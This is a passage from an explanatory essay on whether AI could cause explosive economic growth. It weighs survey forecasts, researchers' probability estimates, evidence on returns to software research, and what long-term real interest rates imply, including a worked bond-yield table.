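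The distinction is easy to miss in public debate. In October 2026, according to Financial Express, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting in Bangkok that under one model American GDP "could reach $44 trillion by 2030", though he acknowledged that the figure sounded far-fetched. A month earlier, in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), he had said that AI would become very good but enter the economy more slowly than people think.

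Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. Korinek and colleagues ran their model on the answers of the 3,259 people who completed every relevant question, and the median result was growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median for 2025–29 was 2.4 per cent. The surveys took place months apart, and the first figure is for a single year while the second is a five-year average. But the gap also suggests that people don't work out what their expectations about AI imply for the economy, or that they expect obstacles the model omits.

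### Stated odds of explosive growth

Davidson put the chance that AI able to replace people in most jobs would arrive early enough this century at more than 30 per cent, and the chance of explosive growth if it did at more than one in three. Multiplying these lower limits gives more than 10 per cent, but his actual estimate, given in an appendix to his study, was about 30 per cent. Chances of 90 per cent for the technology and one in three for the growth would produce that estimate, as would chances of 60 and 50 per cent.

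The survey helps show that his disagreement with economists is mostly about how the economy would respond to the technology. If he was right to give the technology a 30 per cent chance, but the typical economist was right that even growth above 7 per cent would then have at most a 10 per cent chance, the chance of explosive growth would be below 3 per cent. Better forecasts of when the technology will arrive would therefore not settle the disagreement.

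Erdil and Besiroglu estimated roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. This is higher than the minimum probability Davidson gave under the same condition.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu described an attempt to measure returns to research in software. Volunteers who improve Stockfish, a free chess program, test each proposed change by playing the new version against the old one. Besiroglu and his colleagues compared the number of tests with the computing time that successful changes saved. When research effort grew twice as fast, efficiency improved slightly less than twice as fast, a better return than Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy. But a chess program is unusually easy to improve by trial and error, because volunteers can tell whether a change works after a few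 thousand games.

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, was the sceptic in the Asterisk debate, and he pointed to steady American growth through earlier technological revolutions. Besiroglu thinks AI differs from those technologies because it could supply more workers, and labour receives about two thirds of the world's income. The odds each gives explosive growth therefore depend largely on whether he thinks AI resembles electricity and computers.

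### What expert judgement adds

Economists' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had forecast independently, because they mostly cite the steady growth of the last century and the slow spread of earlier technologies. Someone who has already taken these facts into account would count them twice by treating the survey as separate evidence. The same is true of Davidson's estimate for anyone who already accepts the growth models behind it.

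Economists can allow for things in their forecasts that growth models omit, such as elections, strikes and failed software projects. It is also informative that people who know growth theory don't accept its most dramatic predictions. They may have good reasons that are hard to put into equations, or they may be uncomfortable forecasting something so far from experience.

Track records could help to distinguish these possibilities, but nobody has one for this kind of question. The superforecasters mostly proved their accuracy in a tournament about world politics, where questions were resolved soon enough to score. Their results show that they can weigh evidence and avoid overconfidence, but it is less clear how much this helps them forecast an economy in 2049 with machines that don't yet exist.

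### What interest rates imply

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money if they are wrong. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates to test whether markets expect transformative AI. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. The standard formula is:

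r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is expected growth in consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the return people would want even if they expected no growth. The parameter θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

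Yields on inflation-protected government bonds show long-term real interest rates directly. For much of 2025, the yield on 30-year American bonds of this kind was around 2.5 per cent, about what the formula gives for ordinary growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had concluded from similar evidence that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They argued that fear of an AI catastrophe should raise interest rates too, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings have little reason to save.

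The test works much better against confident predictions of explosive growth than against moderate probabilities. Suppose that consumption per person will grow by 2 per cent a year for 20 years, and that there is then some chance of ten years at 30 per cent. With the same values of ρ and θ, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would have these yields:

| Chance that explosive growth begins after 20 years | Real yield |
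|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| 33 per cent | 4.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 11.7 per cent |

The yield rises slowly at first as the probability of explosive growth increases, because the bond remains valuable in the more likely case of ordinary growth. A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth adds less than half a percentage point, which investors' views about government debt or inflation could easily hide. Yields near 2.5 per cent are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth before the 2050s, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at zero or 10 per cent. Yields on 30-year bonds also don't measure expectations for the second half of the century.

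The formula may not hold well for AI. It treats the population as one person who shares in all the growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all the gains. Workers who expected this might save more in case they lost their jobs, which would push interest rates down. Historically, growth and real interest rates have also been only loosely related.

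In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's model, growth rises by 13 percentage points but the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 per cent. Korinek and colleagues note that they have not yet included the link between growth and the return on capital, and that including it could raise the return substantially. Higher returns would make it more expensive to finance the extra machines on which the scenario depends.

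Investors may also not have thought hard about explosive growth. In an efficient market, a few well-informed traders could correct the others' mistake by betting that long-term bonds would fall in price. But a trader who expects growth to take off in 2046 might have to wait many years for other investors to agree, paying to keep the bet open and risking large losses if yields fell in the meantime. Even if the trader was right, most of the profit might arrive when everyone, including the trader, was becoming rich and had less use for extra money.
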